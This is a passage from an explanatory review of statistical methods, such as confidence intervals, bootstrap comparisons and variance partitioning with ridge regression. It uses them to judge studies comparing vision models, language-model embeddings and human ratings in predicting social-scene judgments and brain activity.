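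Masking the nouns lowered the scores for most ratings, but not significantly for facing or communicating. Masking the verbs also lowered most scores, except those for object use and distance. Predictions of valence and arousal therefore depended on both nouns and verbs, while predictions of communicating depended mainly on verbs, presumably ones like "talking". Shuffling the word order made no significant difference except for spatial expanse and joint action. This may be because none of the ratings measures who did what to whom. For example, a mother scolding her son is probably about as unpleasant to watch as a son scolding his mother.

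The dependence on verbs shows why the comparison with vision models is uneven. Someone who writes "scolds" has already interpreted the faces and gestures as a scolding. The language model then only has to place "scolds" near other unpleasant words, while a video model has to do both steps, starting from pixels. Each caption embedding also averages the impressions of at least five people, which makes it somewhat like a second set of ratings. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions further biased the captions towards social content by asking for the people's "actions and interactions". They find it surprising that the language models didn't do even better.

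The results are therefore good evidence that a few sentences of human description contain much of the information needed to predict valence and arousal. They do not show that language models perceive social scenes better than vision models do, because the language models received descriptions instead of the clips. They also do not show that people rely on language to make these judgments. Garcia and colleagues point out that people make many of them quickly and automatically. The researchers also tried to predict the brain activity of four people who watched the clips, and language models were not the best predictors in any of the eight brain regions examined.

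### How much 50 clips can settle

Even a carefully chosen probe gets an imprecise score from 50 clips. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is to convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.50, z is 0.549, and with 50 clips the standard error is 1/√47 = 0.146. The 95% interval for z is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or 0.263 to 0.835. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.26 and 0.68. A model that scores 0.50 could therefore be mediocre or about as good as the best language model for communicating. Narrowing the interval to about 0.05 on either side would take roughly 860 clips, nearly as many as there are photographs in OASIS.

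A near-repetition of the benchmark suggests that this uncertainty is real. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, tested 351 vision models on the same clips, except for 26 on which their software for locating people's bodies failed, leaving 177 for training and 47 for testing. They also used five groups instead of four to choose the layer and tried a wider range of penalties. With these small changes, CLIP's score for communicating rose from 0.49 to 0.63 and DeiT3's fell from 0.37 to 0.27, tripling the gap between them from 0.12 to 0.36. Their scores for spatial expanse (the size of the scene) moved by less than 0.04.

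When two models' intervals overlap, one may still be reliably better than the other. Both models face the same 50 clips, and a clip with a misleading gesture may lower both scores. A *paired comparison* removes much of this shared error by looking at the difference between the models on the same clips. One way to do this is a *bootstrap* over clips:

1. Draw 50 clips at random from the 50 test clips, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
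2. Calculate both models' correlations on this same draw, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval for the gap.

Suppose both models have a true correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, and their predictions correlate at 0.8 with each other. The difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.15 if each model had its own 50 clips, but about 0.08 if both used the same clips. Using the same clips lowers the gap needed for significance from about 0.30 to 0.15, so the original gap of 0.12 between CLIP and DeiT3 would still be inconclusive. The bootstrap also leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the probes to one particular set of 200 clips.

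Two tests by Qin and Isik illustrate why the pairs have to come from the clips. In the first, a probe that used only the three-dimensional positions of people's joints predicted how much people face each other better than the average vision model did, by 0.25. The test shuffled the clips' ratings and gave p = 0.04. In the second, they extended each vision model's embedding with 12 numbers describing where the two people are and which way they face. Predictions of spatial expanse improved by an average of only 0.06, but p was below 0.001.

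The smaller improvement has the smaller p-value because the second test randomly swapped each model's scores with and without the extra numbers. This treats the 351 models as the sample, so the result shows that the improvement is consistent across models on these 47 clips. If the clips happen to suit the extra numbers, all the models benefit, and testing more models would not reveal the problem. A bootstrap over clips would test whether the improvement is likely to hold for new clips, which is usually what researchers want to know.

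A related problem is that comparing the best model in each class favours the class with more models. Garcia and colleagues chose layers without using the test clips, but picking the highest-scoring model does use them. If every image and video model had a true correlation of 0.40 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.12, the best of 8 video models would score about 0.57 on average, and the best of 348 image models about 0.75. The larger class's real advantage is smaller, because real models make similar errors and some of the 348 seem to be duplicates. For example, two versions of ConvNeXt Large have identical scores in all eight brain regions.

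Garcia and colleagues mention this bias and argue that it strengthens their conclusions when a smaller class wins. This holds for the language models, which produced the best score for all five social and action ratings even though there were far fewer of them. The argument doesn't apply to comparisons of averages, which don't rise with the number of models but do depend on which models are available. In this collection, for example, all the models trained on Kinetics were video models. If video models do better on average, this could be because they process motion, or because they learned from clips of human actions while most of the image models learned from photographs of objects.

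## Variance partitioning: which features make two actions seem alike

The features of a video are often correlated. A video of a fist fight differs from one of a man reading in how much movement it contains, what kind of action it shows and how unpleasant it is to watch. If people find the two videos very different, any of these features could be the reason. *Variance partitioning* separates their contributions by comparing regressions with and without each feature. Ecologists developed a version of it in the early 1990s to distinguish the effects of environment and location on where species live, according to *Covariance among independent variables determines the overfitting and underfitting problems* (Chen, 2014). Dima and colleagues used it to find out which features make people see two everyday actions as alike.

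### From videos to tables of distances

The researchers ran two experiments, each with a different set of three-second videos from the Moments in Time dataset. The first set had 152 videos, with eight for each of 18 activities, such as cooking and driving, and eight without people. The second had 65. Most of the activities come from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. The researchers added fighting to widen the range of valence, and hiking to vary the setting.

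Participants dragged videos inside a circle on a computer screen, putting similar ones close together. They saw at most eight at a time and could use any criteria they liked. The software kept bringing back videos that a participant had placed close together, to capture finer differences. The researchers then converted each person's arrangements into a table of distances between pairs of videos.

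*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares such tables. Suppose three videos have valence ratings of 1, 2 and 5. The first two are 1 apart, the last two 3 apart, and the first and last 4 apart. If people also place the first two videos close together and the third far away, valence predicts their judgments well. Dima and colleagues made a table like this for each of 17 features. For features with many numbers, such as the output of a neural network, they used the ordinary geometric distance. For the type of activity, the table records only whether two videos show the same type.

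As the 2013 review *Representational geometry* explains, the advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require matching the parts of one representation to those of another. A valence rating is a single number, a network's output may have a thousand numbers, and an arrangement on a screen has no features, but each produces a table of the same size.

A distance table normally gives every number in an embedding the same weight, whereas a ridge probe can weight each one differently. If only 20 of an embedding's 1,000 numbers vary with valence, a probe may find them, while the distances mostly reflect the other 980. A poor match between tables therefore doesn't show that valence can't be decoded from the embedding.

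The researchers measured the match with a rank correlation called *Kendall's τA*. For every two pairs of videos, it checks whether the same pair is further apart in both tables. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.

### Unique and shared variance

Suppose two sources, A and B, both predict the human distances. Let R²(A) be the explained variance of a regression on A alone, and R²(A,B) that of a regression on both. Then

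unique to A = R²(A,B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A,B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A,B).

The three parts add up to R²(A,B). When each source is a single table of distances, three correlations are enough to calculate everything. If A and B correlate at a and b with the human distances, and at c with each other, then

R²(A,B) = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²).

Suppose valence correlates with judged similarity at 0.40, arousal correlates with it at 0.35, and the two correlate with each other at 0.60. Alone, valence explains 0.16 of the variance in judged similarity and arousal explains 0.1225. Together they explain (0.2825 − 0.168)/0.64, or about 0.179. Valence therefore uniquely explains 0.179 − 0.1225 = 0.056, arousal uniquely explains 0.179 − 0.16 = 0.019, and the shared part is 0.104.

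On its own, arousal explains about three-quarters as much variance as valence does, but its unique part is a third the size of valence's. More than half of the variance the two explain is shared, and the regression can't show whether that shared part reflects people's use of valence, of arousal or of something correlated with both. In this example, valence could account for anywhere from 0.056 to 0.16 of the variance.

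A feature can predict well and still explain no detectable unique variance. *Neural representations of dynamic facial expressions in rSTS*, a conference abstract with preliminary results from ten people, reports that ratings of arousal and communicativeness were among the best predictors of activity in a brain region that responds to moving faces. But only people's judgments of how similar the expressions looked explained unique variance.

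### When the shared part is negative

Suppose A correlates at 0.40 with the human distances, B doesn't correlate with them at all, and A and B correlate at 0.50 with each other. B explains nothing alone, but adding it to A raises R² from 0.16 to 0.16/0.75, or about 0.213. B's unique variance is therefore about 0.053, and the shared part is 0.16 + 0 − 0.213 = −0.053.

This effect is called *suppression*. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and SuppressionEcts are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) defines its classical form as a variable that is unrelated to the outcome but improves the regression, and attributes the extra explained variance to the other variable. For example, A could be rated arousal and B how much the camera shakes. Raters may find shaky videos more intense, while people who arrange the videos ignore the shaking. A quarter of the variation in A (0.50²)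 is then related to shaking and doesn't help predict the human distances. The regression gives B a weight of −0.27, which removes the shaking from the arousal ratings. What remains of A correlates at 0.46 with the human distances.

The gain in prediction is real, but it doesn't mean that people judge similarity by camera shake. "Shared variance" is the sum of what the two sources explain separately, minus what they explain together. It can be negative, as it is here, so it isn't literally an overlap.

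Suppression can occur even when the shared part is positive. In an example from Statistical Horizons' *when do suppressor effects occur*, two sources correlate at 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome and at 0.60 with each other. The second source gets a slightly negative weight, although the shared part comes to +0.0375. Checking the signs of the weights is therefore safer than checking only the shared part.

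Suppression can produce false findings. In *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026) scanned 25 women as they looked at 96 pictures of food. The women then rated the foods for calories and healthiness, and the distance tables for these two ratings correlated at 0.87. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see, neither table matched the brain's (−0.007 for calories and −0.026 for healthiness). But when the researchers controlled for healthiness, the correlation for calories rose to 0.032 and was highly significant.

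Taken at face value, this would mean that V1 represents calories. Marrazzo and colleagues attribute it to suppression instead, and the standard formula for a correlation that controls for a third variable supports them:

(−0.007 + 0.026 × 0.87) / √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.032.

The positive result comes entirely from two slightly negative correlations and the strong overlap between the ratings.

One precaution is to forbid negative weights. Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, when they tested whether other neural networks explained anything about visual cortex that their own network did not. The restriction rules out cases like the camera shake, but not suppression between two sources that correlate negatively with each other and positively with the target. The researchers warn that the unique variances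 they report are probably still too high, but this hardly affects their conclusion, because the largest for another network was only 0.019.

### Three groups and seven regressions

Dima and colleagues kept the ten features whose tables correlated significantly with people's arrangements in at least one experiment, and sorted them into three groups:

- **Visual:** whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, and the output of the last layer of AlexNet.
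- **Action:** the type of activity, the body parts involved, how much activity there is, and how far the people are handling objects.
- **Social-affective:** the number of people, how social the events are, valence and arousal.

The regression excluded seven visual features, including brightness, hue and a measure of motion. A feature with no correlation of its own could still have improved the regression through suppression. This effect was probably small, since most of the features correlated only weakly with one another.

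To keep correlations weak, the researchers had drawn 10,000 random sets of videos and kept the one in which the number of people was least related to how social the events looked. Even so, the distance tables for these two features correlated at about 0.3. To check for correlation among all the features, they calculated each feature's *variance inflation factor*, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that feature's variation that the other features explain. The factor averaged 1.34 in the first experiment and 1.37 in the second, so the other nine features explained roughly a quarter of the variation in a typical feature. For two sources that correlate at 0.60, as in the first worked example, it would be 1.56.

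With three groups there are seven possible regressions: one for each group, one for each pair of groups, and one for all three. Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, had used the same scheme to study pictures of places. Writing V, A and S for the visual, action and social-affective groups,

unique to S = R²(V,A,S) − R²(V,A)

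shared by A and S only = R²(V,A) + R²(V,S) − R²(V) − R²(V,A,S)

shared by all three = R²(V) + R²(A) + R²(S) − R²(V,A) − R²(V,S) − R²(A,S) + R²(V,A,S).

The other parts follow by swapping the letters. The table works through an example with invented numbers.

| Groups in the regression | R² | Part of the variance | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.04 | Unique to V | 0.01 |
| A | 0.06 | Unique to A | 0.02 |
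| S | 0.14 | Unique to S | 0.10 |
| V and A | 0.08 | Shared by V and A only | 0.01 |
| V and S | 0.16 | Shared by V and S only | 0.01 |
| A and S | 0.17 | Shared by A and S only | 0.02 |
| V, A and S | 0.18 | Shared by all three | 0.01 |

The seven parts add up to 0.18. The four that involve S add up to 0.14, which is what S explains alone.

### What people's arrangements depended on

In both experiments, the social-affective group explained significantly more unique variance than either of the other groups. The table summarises the results as squared values of Kendall's τA, which Dima and colleagues used in place of R².

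| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 152 | 65 |
| Pairs of videos | 11,476 | 2,080 |
| Participants | 300 online workers | 53 people recruited through a university |
| Estimates per pair | about 11 | 53 |
| Agreement between halves of the data | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Score of all ten features | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Groups with significant unique variance | all three | social-affective only |
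| Unique variance of the social-affective group compared with either other group | more than twice as much | six times as much |

None of the shared parts was significant in either experiment. The second experiment's results are clearer because its data are much more reliable. The ten features' score was 73% of the agreement between the two halves of the data in that experiment, but exceeded the agreement between halves in the first.

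The scores look low partly because a squared τA is not a share of variance. A score of 0.18 means a τA of 0.42. In normally distributed data, that corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.62 and an explained variance of about 0.38. Comparisons between groups within an experiment are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

In both experiments, valence and arousal together explained more unique variance than either of the other social-affective features, the number of people and how social the events were. The comparison is a little unfair because it tests two features against one each time. It also leaves out the visual and action features, which might account for some of what valence and arousal seem to explain.

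### Would other groupings give another answer?

A reviewer of Dima and colleagues' paper for the journal *eLife* objected that some features don't clearly belong to one group. The number of people in a video, for example, is both a social and a visual feature. Dima and colleagues tried several other groupings, moving the amount of activity to the visual group and then the number of people as well. The social-affective group still explained the most.

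The strictest test combined the visual and action features into one group of six and compared it with the four social-affective features. This doesn't change the social-affective group's unique variance, which is still the full score minus the score without that group. But the combined group's unique variance now includes the variance that visual and action features share only with each other. In the invented example, it would be 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the separate groups. In the real data, the social-affective group still had more unique variance than the combined group in both experiments, though only slightly more in the first.

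The same reviewer worried that the remaining correlations between features could bias the regression weights. In ordinary regression, correlation alone makes the weights less certain and can move variance into the shared parts, but it doesn't bias the weights. Poor measurement is a more serious problem. Suppose people arrange videos partly by how they look, and AlexNet's last layer captures this badly. Any better-measured feature that correlates with appearance, such as arousal, will then seem to explain some of the variance that is due to appearance.

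The social-affective group has an advantage of this kind. Three of its four features are average ratings from about 17 people per video, so one set of human impressions is predicting another, while both visual features are fairly crude. The action group also includes two rated features, so comparing it with the social-affective group is fairer. The researchers tried a more detailed measure of how closely the actions are related in meaning and a better motion model, and neither changed the result. But each group's unique variance is unique only relative to these particular features, and a modern video model might capture much more of what people see.

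The choice of videos also affects the results. Groen and colleagues used 30 types of place, selected to keep three sets of features as unrelated as possible: what people can do in a place, which objects it contains, and the output of a neural network. In an earlier study of 311 types of place, the network uniquely accounted for 7.1% of the variance that the three sets explained together. When the researchers reanalysed that study's judgments for only the 30 selected types, this share rose to 28.0%. Reducing the overlap between features makes their effects easier to separate, but the resulting percentages may not hold for the places or actions that people ordinarily see.

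### Held-out judgments and overlapping pairs

Variance partitioning needs held-out data even more than a single probe does. Adding a source to a regression never worsens its fit to the training data, so even a useless source seems to explain some variance there. With n independent observations, p random features produce a training R² of about p/(n − 1) on average. Twenty random features and 100 observations would give about 0.20, more than valence and arousal together explain in the first worked example.

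On held-out data, a useless source adds almost nothing to the joint score and may lower it slightly, which makes the source's unique variance negative. Studies deal with poor held-out scores in different ways. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) replaces negative R² values with zero. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses squared correlations, which can't be negative. But squaring gives a prediction that correlates at −0.2 with the data the same score, 0.04, as one that correlates at +0.2.

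Dima and colleagues fitted their regressions to half of the judgments and tested them on the other half, over 100 random splits. They split the individual judgments of each pair in the first experiment and the participants in the second. Both halves always covered the same videos. The scores therefore measure how well the regressions predict new judgments of those videos, not judgments of new videos. If the few wedding videos happened to be both unusually pleasant and unusually alike in some unmeasured way, that coincidence would appear in both halves.

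The large number of pairs gives little protection against this, because the pairs are not independent. All 11,476 valence distances come from 152 ratings, one for each video. Each video belongs to 151 pairs, so one odd rating changes 151 distances.

Treating the pairs as independent observations can badly overstate statistical significance. Suppose two ratings of 152 videos are unrelated and normally distributed. The correlation between their distance tables has a standard deviation of about 0.037. If the 11,476 pairs of videos were independent, it would be 0.009. A researcher who used the smaller figure would declare the ratings significantly related about 60% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

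A better test shuffles the names of the videos in one table, moving whole rows and columns together so that the table keeps its internal structure. Marrazzo and colleagues used this method to test the unique and shared parts of the variance. The previous section's bootstrap over clips also works here, as long as it draws videos rather than pairs. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) describe how to do this for distance tables in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. When the same item is drawn twice, they leave out the distance between its two copies, which is always zero. For models with fitted weights, they also recommend holding out both people and items, so that the test covers new people judging new items.

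Dima and colleagues' significance tests appear to treat the 100 random splits as the observations. More splits of the same data would then give smaller p-values without adding any evidence. The second experiment is more convincing than the p-values because it found the same ranking with different participants and videos. It can't rule out every coincidence, since the researchers chose both sets of videos in much the same way.

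### When each group matters in the brain

The researchers also used EEG to find out when the brain processes each kind of feature. EEG records electrical activity from the scalp and can follow changes from one millisecond to the next. Fifteen people watched a half-second excerpt of each of the 152 videos ten times and pressed a button when two videos in a row showed the same action.

For every pair of videos, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell from the voltages which one the person was watching. They used its accuracy as the distance between the two videos, because very different brain responses are easy to tell apart. This gave them a new distance table every few milliseconds, whose variance they could partition in the same way as for the arrangements.

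| Part of the variance | When it was significant (milliseconds after the video began) |
|---|---|
| Unique to visual features | 66 to 138 |
| Unique to action features | 162 to 598 |
| Shared by action and social-affective features | 354 to 598 |
| Unique to social-affective features | 446 to 782 |

Dima and colleagues conclude that the brain first extracts visual features, then features of the action, and finally social and emotional ones. The order is plausible, but the measured times depend on how strong each effect is as well as when it begins. A weak effect that starts early becomes significant only once it stands out from the noise.

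Another *eLife* reviewer also raised two possible explanations for the late timing. The brain may need about 400 milliseconds to work out how pleasant an action is, or viewers may need to see that much of the video to have enough information to judge. Dima and colleagues replied that they could not tell which was right from their data, and suggested varying the length of the videos or comparing them with still images.

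Individual features within a group also differed in when, or whether, they correlated with brain activity. The number of people began to correlate after about 180 milliseconds, and valence and arousal after about 400. Ratings of how social the events looked never did, although they were the most reliable ratings for these videos. A later study, *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision*, found that the same kind of rating explained a large unique part of the responses in many areas of the cortex. The two studies may have measured different aspects of brain activity, or defined "social" differently.

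When Dima and colleagues added the better model of motion to the visual group, the visual features' unique share of the variance in the EEG data grew, the action features' share shrank, and the social-affective features' share stayed the same. Some of the variance first attributed only to action features was therefore due to motion that the original visual features had missed.

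## Language-model and human-derived embeddings: two ways to compute the split

In Dima and colleagues' regressions, each feature was a single column of distances between videos. An embedding used as a source can have hundreds or thousands of columns, each with its own weight. The definitions of unique and shared variance stay the same, but the results also depend on how ridge regression shrinks these weights.

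*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how well two embeddings of everyday objects predict brain activity. One embedding came from a language model and the other from people's judgments of which objects are alike.

### Predicting brain activity from definitions

The language model was LLaMA3-70B, trained only to predict the next piece of a text. Xu and colleagues gave it 24 examples, each a definition followed by an arrow and the word it defines, and then a new definition and an arrow. If the new definition is "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", the right answer is "moon". The model named the right object for 89% of definitions. Its embedding of an object is the output of its second-to-last layer at the final arrow, just before it produces the word.

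The human-derived embedding has 66 numbers per object. It was fitted to 4.1 million judgments in which people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Many of the numbers have a recognisable meaning, such as "animal-related", "food-related" or "yellow".

For the brain activity, Xu and colleagues used fMRI recordings, which track changes in blood flow, from three people who viewed 8,740 pictures of 720 objects. They averaged the responses to all pictures of the same object and fitted a separate ridge regression for each *voxel*, a small block of brain tissue. They used twenty-fold cross-validation, holding 36 objects out of each fit, and then divided each R² by the voxel's noise ceiling.

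The language model's embedding by itself predicted activity in much of the visual cortex, even in V1, although the model had received only text. Objects of the same kind tend to look alike, so a regression can partly predict an object's appearance, and therefore V1 activity, from its kind, even if V1 doesn't represent definitions. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, describe a similar case from an earlier study of people watching films. Labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted activity in low-level visual areas, but a joint regression that also included a measure of motion did not use the labels there.

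### Comparing regressions with and without each source

The main procedure in Xu and colleagues' study has three steps:

1. Shorten the language model's embedding to 66 numbers with singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions along which the objects vary most.
2. Fit three ridge regressions for each voxel: one on the language model's embedding, one on the human-derived embedding, and one on both side by side.
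3. Subtract the scores, as in the previous section, to get the unique and shared parts.

(The paper's formula for unique variance has the two sources swapped.)

The two embeddings shared much of the variance they explained, particularly in higher visual areas, which respond to things like faces and places. The language model explained a modest amount of unique variance, mostly in those same areas. The human-derived embedding explained more unique variance in the early visual areas V1 and V2. Xu and colleagues also compared the language model with FastText, which gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers. FastText explained little variance beyond the language model's embedding, which explained considerably more beyond FastText.

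They shortened the language model's embedding because a longer one gives the regression more ways to fit the data. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) deals with the same problem when comparing small and large models. Larger models seemed to gain more from a ridge regression that aligned their embeddings, but this could have been just because their embeddings were longer. The effect remained in all five model families after the researchers reduced every embedding to 256 numbers, using only the training data to choose the reduction.

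Xu and colleagues call their shortened embedding conservative, meaning that it is unlikely to exaggerate the language model's unique variance, but it can exaggerate that of the human-derived embedding. If the discarded dimensions contained information about colour, for example, the subtraction would count that information as unique to the human-derived embedding.

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* gives whole-brain averages for a similar comparison. Seven people listened to stories in a scanner. One set of embeddings came from a layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B, and the other, called SCRIBE, consisted of ratings of each word on 65 properties such as "pleasant", "social" and "motion".

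| Regression | R² | Part of the variance | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B alone | 0.039 | Unique to LLaMA2-7B | 0.011 |
| SCRIBE alone | 0.028 | Unique to SCRIBE | 0.0007 |
| Both | 0.039 | Shared | 0.028 |

LLaMA2-7B also explains about 98% of the variance that SCRIBE explains. Some of this overlap may have little to do with the human brain's own categories, because four language models produced the SCRIBE ratings and two of them are also Llama models. However, the ratings agreed fairly well with those of 921 people.

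### Removing one source before fitting

Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with *orthogonalisation*, which removes one source's information before fitting the other. To find what is unique to the language model:

1. Predict the language model's embedding from the human-derived embedding, and keep only the *residuals*, the differences between the actual and predicted values.
2. Predict each voxel's activity from the human-derived embedding, and again keep only the residuals.
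3. Use ridge regression with 20-fold cross-validation to predict the residual activity from the residual embedding. The resulting R² measures the language model's unique variance.

Swapping the two sources gives the unique variance of the human-derived embedding. Subtracting both unique variances from the joint score gives the shared variance. Xu and colleagues kept the language model's embedding at its full length in this analysis.

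In ordinary regression, scored on the data used to fit it, the two procedures differ only in scale. Orthogonalisation measures unique variance as a share of what the other source left unexplained:

R²(residuals) = [R²(A,B) − R²(B)] / [1 − R²(B)].

In the previous section's example, valence uniquely explained 0.056 of the variance, and arousal alone explained 0.1225. Orthogonalisation would give 0.056 as a share of the 0.8775 left after removing arousal, or 0.064. Xu and colleagues don't mention converting between the two scales, but the difference is small when the removed source explains little of the activity.

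Ridge regression can create a larger difference. LLaMA3-70B's full embedding has 8,192 values per object, far more than the number of objects, so an unpenalised regression on it could reproduce the human-derived embedding exactly and leave no residuals. A penalty prevents this but leaves some shared information in the residuals. Suppose A is an exact copy of B, a single feature that explains 0.36 of a voxel's variance. If the penalty shrinks the weights by a tenth when B is removed, a tenth of B remains in both A and the voxel's activity. The remaining part of A can then explain up to 0.006 of the residual activity (0.0036/0.6436), although A's true unique contribution is zero. If the penalty halves the weights, this false unique variance rises to 0.12.

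The two procedures therefore have different weaknesses, but they gave similar maps. In both, the human-derived embedding explained unique variance in early visual areas. Orthogonalisation used the language model's full embedding, so shortening it to 66 numbers in the other procedure can't be the main reason for this result.

Xu and colleagues also tested what information the language model's embedding lacked by using it to predict each of the 66 human-derived numbers. The numbers for colour were the hardest to predict, followed by those for texture and shape. Predictions of the odd one out from the language model's embedding were also wrong most often when people's choices depended on colour. This makes sense, because the people had seen pictures of the objects and the model had not. These results are good evidence that the human-derived embedding contains visual information missing from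 the language model's.

### One penalty or one for each source

A joint ridge regression normally applies the same penalty to every weight. This can favour a source with more features, because similar features add to the same pattern's sum of squares. Suppose a study has 720 objects and two sources, each with one useful pattern. Source A has 100 nearly identical standardised features that carry its pattern, so the pattern's sum of squares, d², is about 72,000. Source B has a single feature that carries a different pattern, with a d² of 720. The patterns are uncorrelated, and each could explain 0.10 of a voxel's variance.

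If A also contains thousands of useless features, cross-validation may select a strong penalty, such as λ = 7,000. A's pattern then keeps 91% of its weight and B's keeps 9%, by the formula d²/(d² + λ). A pattern that keeps a fraction k of the right weight explains 1 − (1 − k)² of the variance it could explain at the right weight, so A's explains 0.099 and B's explains 0.018. The joint score is 0.117, and 85% of it comes from A.

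The subtraction then gives a misleading split, because a poor joint fit can look like a large overlap. B also explains about 0.099 when fitted alone with a suitable penalty. The shared part therefore comes out as 0.099 + 0.099 − 0.117 = 0.081, even though the two patterns have nothing in common, and each source's unique part falls to 0.018.

A source that predicts more strongly can have a similar advantage without having more features, because cross-validation picks the penalty with the best total score, which depends mostly on the source that explains the most. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* adds that sources may also need different penalties if they are measured in different units or if their features are correlated to different degrees.

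*Banded ridge regression* gives each source its own penalty. It minimises

Σ(y − X_A w_A − X_B w_B)² + λ_A Σw_A² + λ_B Σw_B²,

where X_A and X_B are the two tables of features, w_A and w_B are their weights, and cross-validation chooses both penalties. In the example, a penalty of 7,000 for A and 70 for B lets each pattern keep 91% of its weight. The joint score rises to 0.198, and the shared part falls to zero. Dupré la Tour and colleagues show that separate penalties are equivalent to rescaling the sources and using a single penalty. Here, multiplying B's feature by √(7,000/70) = 10 raises its d² to 72,000, the same as A's.

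Researchers use banded ridge when their sources differ greatly in size. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, for example, combines 1,705 features for the content of films with 6,555 for motion. An alternative, described in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, is to fit a separate ridge regression to each source, with its own penalty, and then combine the predictions.

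The SCRIBE comparison, by contrast, combined 65 properties with LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 embedding dimensions and chose one penalty per voxel for all of them. SCRIBE's unique variance of 0.0007 may therefore be too low and the 98% overlap too high. Xu and colleagues also describe ordinary ridge regression for their joint model. Shortening the embedding gave their two sources the same number of features, but the sources may still have differed in scale or predictive strength.

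Banded ridge can also set a very large penalty for a useless source, which removes it from the regression. But if two sources are nearly identical, it may drop either one or keep both, because all three choices predict about equally well. A source with small weights may therefore still predict well alone, and researchers need to fit each source separately to find out.

With many sources, fitting every combination becomes impractical, because m sources need 2ᵐ − 1 regressions. For the 22 sources in one of Dupré la Tour and colleagues' examples, that is more than four million. They instead split the score of a single joint regression with the *product measure*. If ŷ is the joint prediction and ŷⱼ is the part of it that comes from source j, then that source's share is

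Σŷⱼ(2y − ŷ) / Σy²,

where y is the activity minus its mean. The shares add up to the joint R², though some can be negative. They don't separate unique from shared variance, so a source can get a large share without adding anything to the others.

In *Varying sensitivity to vision and language across the STS*, Small, Lee Masson and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the brain responses of 34 people watching a 45-minute episode of the TV series *Sherlock*. In brain regions that respond to social interactions, visual embeddings explained the most variance, and embeddings of the spoken sentences also contributed. In language regions, visual and language embeddings explained about the same amount. The two kinds of embeddings had little in common for this episode, so there was little shared variance to divide between vision and language.

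### How measurement error creates unique variance

Even a perfectly fitted joint regression can give a source unique variance when it has no information of its own. Suppose a single cause, such as how animal-like an object is, correlates at 0.6 with a voxel's activity. Sources A and B both measure this cause with some error, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the activity. A has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance comes from the cause, and B has a reliability of 0.5. The correlations are then

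A with the activity: 0.6 × √0.7 = 0.502

B with the activity: 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.424

A with B: √0.7 × √0.5 = 0.592.

Alone, A explains 0.502² = 0.252 of the variance and B explains 0.424² = 0.18. The previous section's formula for two sources gives

R²(A,B) = (0.252 + 0.18 − 2 × 0.502 × 0.424 × 0.592) / (1 − 0.592²) = 0.18/0.65 ≈ 0.277.

B's unique variance is therefore 0.277 − 0.252 = 0.025, even though B has no information about the activity beyond what the cause provides. B improves the prediction because it is a second measurement of the same cause, just as two imprecise thermometers together give a better estimate of the temperature than one.

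In general, if the cause correlates at ρ with the activity and the reliabilities are α_A and α_B,

unique to B = ρ²α_B(1 − α_A)² / (1 − α_Aα_B).

B's false unique variance depends strongly on how well A measures the cause.

| Reliability of A | Unique variance of B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.060 |
| 0.7 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, so the link between them should disappear once a regression controls for temperature. It did disappear in simulated data for 120 days when the regression used recorded temperature. But when the regression instead used people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. Ice cream sales appeared to make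 a significant contribution of their own in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

More data makes this error more likely, because a larger sample can detect a smaller effect and the false unique variance doesn't shrink. In the example with A and B, a standard test would find B's contribution significant about a quarter of the time with 50 independent observations and almost always with 720. Held-out data doesn't help either, because B does improve predictions for new objects. The mistake is to conclude that B measures something different from A. Dividing by the noise ceiling corrects for noise in the brain recordings, but not for error in the sources.

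An embedding can have this problem even though a frozen model always produces the same numbers for the same input. The 66 numbers that Xu and colleagues kept from the language model may reflect an object's category only roughly, and the human-derived embedding may be rough in other ways. Weights estimated from 684 training objects are also imprecise. The language model's modest unique variance in higher visual areas could therefore arise because both embeddings measure the same categories imperfectly. This explanation is less plausible for the human-derived embedding's unique variance in early visual areas, since the tests of colour, texture and shape identified information that the language model's embedding lacked.

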